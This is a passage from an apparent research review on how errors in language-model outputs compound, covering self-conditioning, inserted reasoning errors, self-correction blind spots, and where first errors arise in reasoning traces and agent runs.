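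That ratio grew mostly because larger models made fewer errors after true claims. A false claim raised the error rate by 6 percentage points for the 0.6B model, 20 for the 1.7B model and 21 for both the 4B and 8B models, so the added risk was about the same from 1.7B upward.

The ratio also doesn't prove that one false claim caused another. Suppose half of all texts are about obscure people and 60% of the claims in them are false, compared with 20% in the other half, and no claim affects any other. Over long texts, a claim is then false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% of the time after a true one, a factor of 1.5. Leaving out texts that are wholly true or wholly false, as Chakrabarti did, removes only the extreme cases.

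An intervention gives better evidence. While the model was writing, Chakrabarti watched for places where it gave unusually little weight to the stronger model's preferred token, and there replaced its probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_model(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average gap. The λ term penalizes tokens whose gap is far from the average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. Suppose the model gives three tokens 40%, 40% and 20%, while the stronger model gives them 60%, 20% and 0.2%. Halving the variance changes the model's probabilities to about 9%, 80% and 11%. The third token, to which the stronger model gives only 0.2%, becomes about half as likely, but the first token, the stronger model's top choice, loses even more. The method therefore needs the stronger model to identify the extreme tokens, but doesn't copy its choice.

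In the rest of the text, Qwen3-8B's rate of false claims fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Across six models from three families, the reduction ranged from 35% to 74%, with almost no change in length. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, so their improvement probably didn't come from just disturbing the text. But Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen and OLMo figures come from about 20 texts per model. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit, since a user with access to a stronger model could use that model instead.

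A second version of the test, which reduced the spread only between one false claim and the next, prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This result is less convincing because every text had been selected for having a false second claim, so almost any change to the wording between the two claims would have prevented some of them. If Qwen3-8B's next claim is false about half the time after a fabrication, sampling again would prevent about half of these second false claims.

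### Semantic entropy on later fabrications

Semantic entropy is a way to detect fabrications by asking a model the same question many times. The system groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so differences in wording alone don't raise it. If the model gives a different birthplace for someone each time, the entropy is high and the model is probably guessing.

Chakrabarti adapted the method to single claims. For each claim, a separate program judged whether each of 25 other responses to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. In Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.255 for the first false claim in a run and 0.167 for the false claims directly after it. At all four model sizes, the score was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones.

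Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model having committed itself and no longer registering doubt. The drop could also occur because the 25 responses start afresh from the prompt and don't contain the first false claim. If later claims are about finer details, most of the other responses won't mention them, and the score will be low because nearly all the responses "do neither". A lower score on false claims also doesn't establish that detection got worse, because detection depends on how true claims in the same positions score as well. The paper leaves a direct comparison of detectors to later work.

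### Why larger models can start better and degrade faster

Chakrabarti used LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, to estimate how often each model's claims were false at the start of a response and how much that rate rose by the end. The last two columns below can be calculated approximately from the first two.

| Model | False at start | Relative rise | False at end | Rise in points |
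|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model's error rate more than doubles over a response, while the smallest model's hardly changes. The largest model is still far more accurate at the end than the smallest is at the start. A large model can begin with facts it knows well, so its accuracy has more room to fall than a small model's, which is low from the start. Accuracy falls by the most percentage points in the 4B model, so the title's claim that reliability scales inversely holds only for relative decline.

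Chakrabarti's explanation is that training reduces a larger model's average gap faster than the gap's spread. The spread's share of the squared gap rose from 31% at 1.7B parameters to 49% at 14B. A larger model agrees with the stronger model more often, but its rare disagreements are more extreme relative to its usual ones.

Long answers may become less accurate simply because models run out of facts they can recall reliably, rather than because early errors spread. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and found that 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. To test whether errors were spreading, they made the first sentence false, for example by changing a date of birth, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and accuracy over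 the whole continuation was slightly higher than without the change. The correlation between errors in consecutive claims was about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. But accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when the model split 400 words between two topics than when it wrote them all on one, which is consistent with it running out of reliable facts.

These results are compatible with those on prime numbers, because a wrong date of birth has little bearing on an account of someone's career, whereas the claim that 9677 is not prime has to be justified with a factor. Snowballing should therefore be strongest where later statements have to support an earlier one. This is common in mathematical reasoning, which Chakrabarti didn't study, so the figures from biographies may not apply there.

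### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 that answered immediately unless told otherwise. Chakrabarti's study has a single author, and its labels were generated by a model and no human spot-checked them.

The closest test on newer models is *PHRBench* (2026), which gave 18 models science and coding questions with either true or false context. False context lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.5% to 46.4%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the drop grew from 4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8 points at 72 billion. But both models lost about 15% of their starting accuracy, so the larger model's bigger drop again partly reflects its higher starting point.

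The false statements in *PHRBench* came from the researchers, so the benchmark measures how easily a model is misled, not whether it defends its own mistakes. GPT-5.2's responses averaged about 45 tokens, which leaves little room for an error to lead to others or for the model to correct it.

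## Experiments that put errors into a model's context

Errors can cluster because a problem is hard for a model, which is hard to distinguish from snowballing by observation alone. In an insertion experiment, researchers decide which contexts contain an error, so the problem's difficulty no longer determines whether there is an earlier mistake. If the model does worse on the same problem with the error than without it, the error is the cause.

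A wrong final answer doesn't prove that the inserted mistake induced a new error, because the model may only have inherited that mistake. Most insertion experiments, though not the one on self-conditioning, score only the final answer, so they mix inherited errors with induced ones.

### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the steps. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number, between −99 and 99, to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the history gave 140 when the true total was 150, and the next number was 12, then 152 counted as correct.

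Accuracy could have fallen over a run because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounts for some of the fall. Raising the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, an effect called self-conditioning, even though the context stayed the same length.

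Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as its error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including the pattern in a history full of wrong totals.

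Research on small models that use software tools supports this explanation. These models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested which part of the record causes this. Cutting the error message down to a category name made almost no difference. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 13.2 nats, making a repeat roughly 550,000 times less likely. The description kept the diagnosis, so the wording of the call had caused the repetition. When the same call had failed twice, the effect grew by another 3.3 nats, a factor of about 28.

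Hiding the errors also helped in the running-sum task. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, the models kept going for longer, but this works only because the task needs nothing older than the last total. Telling models to recheck the previous total before continuing helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

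Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks to see whether the effect matters outside an artificial task. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes. These estimates are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find a better action.

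### Reasoning models and wrong answers in the context

Earlier errors did not affect reasoning models. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task correctly instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Alternatively, the set-up may have protected the models by removing their earlier thinking between turns and leaving only the answers, so that they worked on each turn afresh. None of the thinking that the researchers inspected referred to earlier answers.

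The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and under either one it provides little evidence about errors within a single chain, where the faulty working stays in the context and later steps depend on it. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't protect ordinary models in the same way. When the history included written working, their accuracy still fell as the error rate rose.

Reasoning models do worse when the context contains a complete failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most open models' scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Averaged over four problem sets, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 33 points, GPT-5's by 2.9 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.7. Each set had only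 10 to 21 problems, so the small drops for the two strongest models are uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely new solutions resembled the wrong ones in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch. Stating in the prompt that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had itself concluded that the attempt was wrong, its accuracy stayed far below normal while the attempt remained in its context. The OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered fully or almost fully in such cases.

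An error in the context can also make a model look more certain. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestions or as the model's own earlier replies. Performance fell by 10% to 62%, depending on the model, and fell further as the number of wrong replies grew. When models erred, they often repeated the answer they had been shown. Their entropy also fell after they had seen answers in the context. A detector that treats low entropy as a sign of reliability would therefore be more likely to miss a copied mistake.

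### Early and late errors within a chain

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about which errors in a chain do the most harm. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to GSM8K school arithmetic problems, slightly changed a number in one step, and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. In four-step solutions, accuracy fell by 14.64 points when the change was in step 2, 29.56 in step 3 and 51.69 in step 4. Reversing an operation, such as changing a plus to a minus, also did more harm in later steps. In three-step solutions, it lowered accuracy by 17.91 points at step 2 and 56.78 at step 3. Their method for correcting such errors, ASCoT, therefore concentrates its checks on late steps. They argue that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and loses the flexibility to revise it.

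A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that the last step usually contains the answer. If 150 / 5 = 30 becomes 150 / 5 = 32, the model only has to copy out the result, and it has no later steps in which to correct the error. After a change in step 2, it has two more steps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also report no results for changes to step 1, so their experiment doesn't test the earliest errors.

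Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, conclude that the first step matters most. They count everything the model writes before the word "Alternatively" as the first step, so their steps are very long. When the answer implied by the first step was wrong, the model's final accuracy was about 40% lower. This is only a correlation, though it held among problems of similar difficulty.

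For a causal test, the researchers took the model's own correct write-up of a solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This change cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. Although the altered text comes first in the chain, it is a complete solution with a wrong result, so the test is more like changing the last step than introducing an early error. Its result therefore agrees with the ASCoT result better than the two papers' titles suggest.

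Flawed openings that a model had actually written did less damage. Liao and colleagues collected such openings, averaging 1,355 tokens, for 53 competition problems and had eight reasoning models continue from them. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points compared with starting from scratch, or two to six problems, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The selection of openings had even favored large losses, because the researchers had discarded every opening from which either of two test models recovered.

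Other early errors can be far more harmful. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce an error, and then let the original model finish. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Six other models lost 61.6 points on average, and those with fewer than 30 billion parameters rarely recovered.

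Even Qwen2.5-72B fell from 95.1% to 41.8%, a much larger drop than a changed number in step 2 caused in the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The kind of error may explain the difference. Some of Silver and colleagues' changes altered the meaning of the problem, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5", and every later step then follows validly from the misreading. An error's position is thus only one influence on how much harm it does, and comparing results from different kinds of error can't measure the effect of position.

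### How reasoning models recover

The largest test of recovery is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their reasoning models could solve, plus several hundred problems in science and logic. They cut each model's own correct chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text there in one of seven ways. The model then wrote eight continuations and counted as having recovered if at least five reached the right answer.

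In most cases the models recovered nearly every time, whether the change was a false mathematical claim, a faulty step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five faulty steps with their own reasoning in between. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, recovering in 65% of cases when the researchers intervened 30% of the way through, compared with 99% for the much larger QwQ-32B. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it continued the small model's chains, but the small model recovered only 67% of the time when it continued QwQ-32B's.

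Here, earlier changes did more harm than later ones, the reverse of the ASCoT result. The difference in design may explain this. A reasoning model's chain often contains the answer well before the end, so a faulty step at the 90% mark contradicts work the model has already done and checked.

Models use extra tokens to recover. The table gives the median change in chain length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text.

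| Change to the chain | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% |
| Faulty step | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Random characters | +18% |
| Start of an unrelated chain | +35% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% |

Repairing a faulty step therefore adds fairly little to the length of the reasoning, at least for models that can repair it. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is an outlier. Its chains grew about fivefold after a faulty step, but they grew just as much after a correct step written by another model, so the error didn't cause the growth.

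Von Recum and colleagues attribute recovery largely to expressions of doubt such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. That share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing kept the meaning but removed most of the hedging. The models then continued in the same assured style, with only 8% of sentences expressing doubt, and got more answers wrong than after any other change. Silver and colleagues saw something similar in QwQ, which solved 66% of problems after an error in its own opening but only 24% after an error in an opening written by another model. How often a model checks itself seems to depend partly on the style of the text it is continuing.

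Adding "Wait" after the inserted text tests whether making the model doubt that text is enough for it to recover. On the logic problems, this raised recovery by up to 20 points when the text had led the model to an unrelated topic, but by less than one point when the text was a faulty step. Recovery from faulty steps was already so high that it had little room to improve.

### Recognizing a bad thought and recovering from it

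In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report much less favorable results. They tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of bad reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an incorrect solution to the right question. They first showed a model a passage of bad reasoning and asked whether it was useful. Then they placed the same passage at the start of the model's own thinking and let the model continue.

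The larger models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked, but accuracy fell sharply when the same passages appeared in the models' own thinking. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its accuracy. The researchers read 30 failures of the largest model after it received only the first tenth of an unrelated passage. In 28, it continued with the wrong topic. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-examine its reasoning, but only details within that topic. The smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest on these short passages.

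The models were poor, however, at identifying incorrect solutions, which matter most for snowballing. Even when asked to identify them, they did much worse than at solving the same questions from scratch. This may be partly because the instructions told them not to solve the question, though solving it is the most obvious way to check a solution. Appending "But wait, let me think again" to an incorrect solution improved accuracy, but at best to about half its normal level. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

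Von Recum and colleagues changed one passage in an otherwise correct chain that the model had written itself. Yang and colleagues gave the model only an incorrect solution, complete through to a wrong answer. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the two studies' results. A model can reject a faulty step by comparing it with the correct work around it, but when it has only a wrong solution, it must start again without being prompted to. An early error that the model makes itself is closer to the second case, because little correct work comes before it.

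### The same error in a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that a model's response to an error depends on whose words it appears in. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One simple example is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. When a user makes the claim, the model corrects it. When the claim is in the model's own reply, the model may just end its turn. The "self-correction blind spot" is the relative gap between the two:

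blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error, but in 28% after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Since these models could correct the same error in a user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why they failed to correct it in their own replies. One confound is that a model responds to a user's error in a fresh reply, but has to correct an error in its own reply partway through that reply. The gap may therefore reflect the position of the error as well as its apparent author.

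Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The median example in the instruction data used for ordinary models contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians for two collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170 per example. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. But the blind spot is defined on inserted errors, so this doesn't establish that the model became better at correcting errors it makes itself.

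### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training on artificial errors teaches models to correct their own. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One solution in five contained artificial errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training skipped the faulty steps, so the models learned to respond to errors without learning to make them. Accuracy in multiplication was less than 5 points higher than after training on correct solutions alone. In Sudoku, it was about 10 points higher for two of the models and no higher for the third.

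The models had learned to recognize artificial errors but often missed natural ones. Wu and colleagues took the natural errors from the same base model after training it on correct solutions only. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of artificial errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma recognized 83% of artificial errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognized 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases that it failed to correct.

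In multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had their generator produce 10,000 errors at the same point in the working. For at least 95% of the natural errors, one of these was an exact match. The generator was therefore producing the kinds of error that models make, so unrealistic errors are not the explanation. But a model makes its own mistakes on the calculations it handles badly, and it may well handle them badly again when it checks. An artificial error can fall on a calculation that the model would normally get right, where the mistake is easy to see.

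Tsui's data support the same conclusion. Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The high recovery rates in insertion experiments therefore probably overstate how often models recover from natural errors, especially because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve. Some estimates of harm may also be too high, because few natural mistakes look like a finished solution with the answer changed by 1. Insertion experiments also can't measure how often errors arise naturally or where in a chain they begin.

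The difference between inserted and natural errors also matters for testing confidence scores. An inserted number tends to have a low token probability because the model would seldom have written it, whereas a natural error is text the model chose, often with high probability. A detector based on token probabilities can therefore perform better on inserted errors than it would in use. Silver and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by inserting wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability. They couldn't try this because the services they used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities.

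## Where first errors occur in ordinary reasoning and agent runs

Insertion experiments set where an error occurs, so researchers who want to find where errors begin on their own have to label reasoning without inserted errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using problems from two American mathematics contests, the AMC and the AIME. They split solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each segment as valid or invalid, with human checks.

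Over 85% of transitions from a valid segment to an invalid one occurred in the first 30% of the trace, and token entropy spiked where the invalid reasoning began. Of the failed traces, 43.5% had exactly one invalid segment. Failed traces were also much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the reasoning had gone wrong. That text was coherent and consistent with the mistaken premise.

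A single invalid segment followed by pages of coherent text looks more like inheritance than snowballing. Only segments that introduce an error are labeled invalid, so a step that follows validly from an earlier wrong value can count as valid. In traces with several invalid segments, earlier errors may have caused later ones, but the labels don't show whether they did or the problem was just hard.

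### Why the errors look so early

The 30% mark is relative to the length of the whole trace, including the text after the error. A mistake in segment 12 comes 60% of the way through a 20-segment trace, but only 15% of the way through an 80-segment one. Failed traces ran long, so their errors appear early partly because so much text follows them.

The token limit matters for the same reason. The limit was 10,000 tokens in the paper's main experiments, and the model averaged about 8,900 on the 2024 AIME problems and solved 20% of them. Even if every successful trace had used the full 10,000, the failed ones would have averaged more than 8,600, so many of them probably ended at the limit. A higher limit would have let these traces run longer and made the same errors look even earlier.

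The definition of "invalid" also affects the result. A segment is invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the correct answer, so mistakes that the model repairs or that cancel out don't count. In one successful trace in the paper, from a run that used the correction method GUARD, the model computes 4 × 1521 × 1269 as 7,718,596 instead of 7,720,596. It then subtracts correctly using that number and gets 10,892,000. Next it states that 10,892,000 equals 1089 × 10,000, which is actually 10,890,000, and this second mistake cancels the first. The final answer is right, so neither false statement meets the definition.

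Some failures start when a model abandons correct work. In another of the paper's examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model sets up a geometry problem correctly, abandons the method when the numbers grow large, and runs out of tokens. In a third, a 7-billion-parameter model calculates the right wavelength, 4.49 cm, but rejects it as implausibly long and never returns to it. A detector that looks for the first wrong calculation would miss both failures, because neither starts with one.

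The percentages may also rest on few traces, because the paper's AMC and AIME test sets contain 100 problems and the model fails about two thirds of them in a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues report error positions only for this small model, though they test GUARD on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Whether another continuation would have worked

Zhu and colleagues also returned to the last valid segment before each failure and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model could sometimes solve those problems from that point. The test doesn't measure recovery from an error, because the new continuations start before the error.

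The figure depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 34% of the time. A comparison with attempts that start from the problem alone would show whether the correct opening helped, but the paper doesn't include one.

In the remaining failures, up to 80% of the total, none of the sampled continuations succeeded even with the error removed. Many of these problems may have been too hard for the model. This result weakens the paper's suggestion that a few early choices decide the outcome, because in most failures a different choice at that point wasn't enough.

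### Early errors are common, and late errors can do more harm

These results seem to conflict with the insertion experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in which late errors lowered accuracy more than early ones. But the two studies measured different quantities:

share of failures that begin at a position ∝ (chance that an error begins there) × (chance that an error there ruins the answer)

The insertion experiment measured the last factor. Zhu and colleagues measured something close to the whole product, because their labels count only errors that made the model's answer wrong. Suppose that out of 100 solutions, 40 first go wrong in the first half and 10 in the second. If half of the early errors and 90% of the late ones ruin the answer, early errors cause 20 failures and late errors cause 9. Early errors then account for 69% of failures, although a late error is almost twice as likely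 to ruin the answer.

A model has fewer steps in which to recover from a late error. At the 10% recovery rate per step used earlier in the two-state chain, it has a 19% chance of recovering if two steps remain and a 99% chance if 40 remain. By this reasoning, if a monitor can check only a few steps, the choice of steps should depend on both how often errors begin at each one and how much harm those errors do.

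The insertion result also comes from an ordinary model's three- and four-step solutions. Von Recum and colleagues altered much longer chains, and the early changes did more harm there. Early errors may therefore be both more common and more harmful in long reasoning traces.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed agent run

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results. Agents make many mistakes that don't matter, so researchers look for the one that caused a run to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistaken action for which substituting a correct one, and letting the later actions adjust, would have made the run succeed.

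Three experts applied this definition to 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They needed 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. On the same task, the best method using GPT-4o found the exact step only 14.2% of the time, and accuracy approached zero on logs of more than 90 steps.

The definition leaves a lot to judgment. Correcting almost any early mistake would rescue the run if every later action went well, unless the agent had already done something irreversible. Annotators therefore have to decide which mistakes the agent would have overcome anyway.

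*AgentDebug* (2025) describes agent failures as cascades, in which a single root-cause error spreads through later decisions. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that failed runs also contain many other errors, most of which agents repair. Qi, Yin and colleagues marked every mistake in 50 failed runs from two earlier collections and found 381 wrong steps out of 1,373, or 7.6 per run, with one critical error in each run. Of the other 331 errors, agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% never mattered, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used. A perfect detector of wrong steps would flag seven or eight steps in a typical failed run, only one of them critical.

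These shares are rough. Agreement between annotators was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and 0.38 on what happened to the error afterward, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A step counted as wrong only if all three annotators marked it wrong, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

### Early, middle or late

Decisive errors in agent runs often come in the middle or later, unlike those in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics traces, which clustered at the start. Qi and colleagues found this pattern when they labeled another 486 failed runs, 400 in simulated customer service and 86 in software engineering. They attribute it to the structure of the tasks, in which agents gather information before they make important decisions.

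Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. In failed runs, first errors were most common at the very beginning and the very end. Errors appeared in 2.9% of search segments, compared with 60.5% of segments in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Searching makes up the largest part of these runs, which may explain why fewer first errors fell in the middle.

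Errors therefore seem to begin where an agent commits to something, which happens at different points in different tasks. One research agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. In the first segment, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking the clues against it. In the third, it called the match a strong candidate. In the seventh, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. That claim contradicts what the agent already knew about the match and supports its earlier choice, so it looks like an induced error. Most of the simpler automated checks flagged this contradiction but missed the premature choice that led to it.

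Such lapses may also occur without an error in the context. In *Aegis* (2025), agents running on GPT-4.1 already had the information they needed in 75% of their failures on airline tasks and 88% on retail tasks. When the researchers gave the model some of the failed operations in isolation, it consistently performed them correctly. They attribute the failures to distraction by other material in the context, which can occur even if all of that material is true.

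### One failed run, three possible answers

A customer-service run from Qi and colleagues shows how much the labeled position of an error depends on the question the label answers. A user wanted to change a flight booking and upgrade to business class for no more than $200. Upgrading both flights cost too much. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although its instructions required all flights in a booking to share the same cabin class.

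When the agent tried to make the change, the system priced both flights as business class, and the payment failed. The agent treated this as a payment problem. It tried another gift card, proposed a split payment that the system didn't allow, and retried a card that had already failed. At step 45, it transferred the user to a human. The attempted upgrade inherits the error from step 25. The claim that the payment could be split is false in itself and was probably induced.

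Annotators chose step 25 as the critical error, but the agent had already made a mistake at step 9, when it searched for flights without applying the user's time limits, though it still found a suitable one. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tells its judge to find the first failure, defined as the first departure from what an ideal agent would have done. Taken literally, that rule points to step 9. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* instead looks for the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable. Here that was arguably step 45, because until then the agent could have told the user that a partial upgrade wasn't possible.

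Newer models still have difficulty finding the critical step. Qi and colleagues gave seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only the failed run and asked them to name the step. The best model's accuracy averaged 31% across seven sets of runs, and no model exceeded 18% on the software runs, which averaged 120 steps. Their own method raised these figures to 34% and 24%.

### A false belief that lasted for hours

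Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that acted on a false belief for many hours. The model was playing a Pokémon game through a system built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. It kept looking for an item called TEA, which exists in a later remake but not in the version it was playing. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information gets into the goals and summaries that the agent relies on, which can take a long time to undo.

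The original error probably came from the model's training data, which mixes up different versions of the game. Each search was a sensible way to pursue the false goal, so the agent could keep going without making any new mistakes. A failed search also gives little reason to drop the goal, since it looks the same whether the item is somewhere else or doesn't exist. A detector that judged each action against the agent's stated goal would have found little wrong.

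This is an anecdote from a public project rather than a commercial product, so it doesn't show how often agents get stuck in this way.

### What the labels leave open

The main collections of labeled agent runs all come from benchmarks.

| Source | Labeled runs | Tasks | What annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 failed | Web and general research questions | Earliest decisive error |
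| *AgentDebug* | 200 failed | Simulated household tasks, research questions, shopping | Root-cause error |
| Qi and colleagues | 486 failed | Simulated customer service, software engineering | Earliest critical error |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 failed and successful | Web research | Every harmful segment |

No public collection of runs from a deployed product appears to have labels for each step. Most evidence from practice comes from developers' reports. In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one respondent wrote that in many failures the output "looks correct but is logically wrong". According to the paper, such faults can spread unnoticed through a chain of reasoning. This is consistent with the labeled runs, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur or at which step they first appear. Both may also differ between benchmark tasks and ordinary use, for instance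 because a real user may notice a mistake and correct it.

Labels on failed agent runs can't prove what caused the failure either, since the task may just have been hard. The airline run is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a reader can trace the payment problems back to the partial upgrade. But nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded without that mistake, and it had also been leaving a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations since step 13. Annotators for Qi and colleagues judged what would have happened, but they didn't rerun anything to check.

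Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks with written feedback about the critical error, which raised an agent's average success rate from 78% to 89%. Feedback from a simpler diagnosis raised it to 87%, so most of the gain didn't depend on their more accurate method of locating errors. Some of the gain may not have come from feedback at all, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt by chance and the experiment didn't include reruns without feedback.

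A direct test would return the agent to the point just before the labeled error, correct only that step and let the agent continue many times. It would then compare these runs with continuations from the same point without the correction. This is feasible for mathematics, where the text is the whole state of the problem. For agents, it also requires restoring the websites, files and user replies exactly as they were.

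## Tests of confidence that models state at each step

The simplest way to look for an error while a model is still writing is to have the model rate each of its own steps. This requires no access to token probabilities or internal activations. In Theron's version, the model numbers its steps and follows each one with its step confidence and its prefix confidence, which the prompt calls "On-track". On the pencil problem, the output might look like this:

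```
Step 1: 12 × 15 = 170
[Step confidence: 98%]
[On-track: 98%]
Step 2: 170 − 30 = 140
[Step confidence: 99%]
[On-track: 98%]
```

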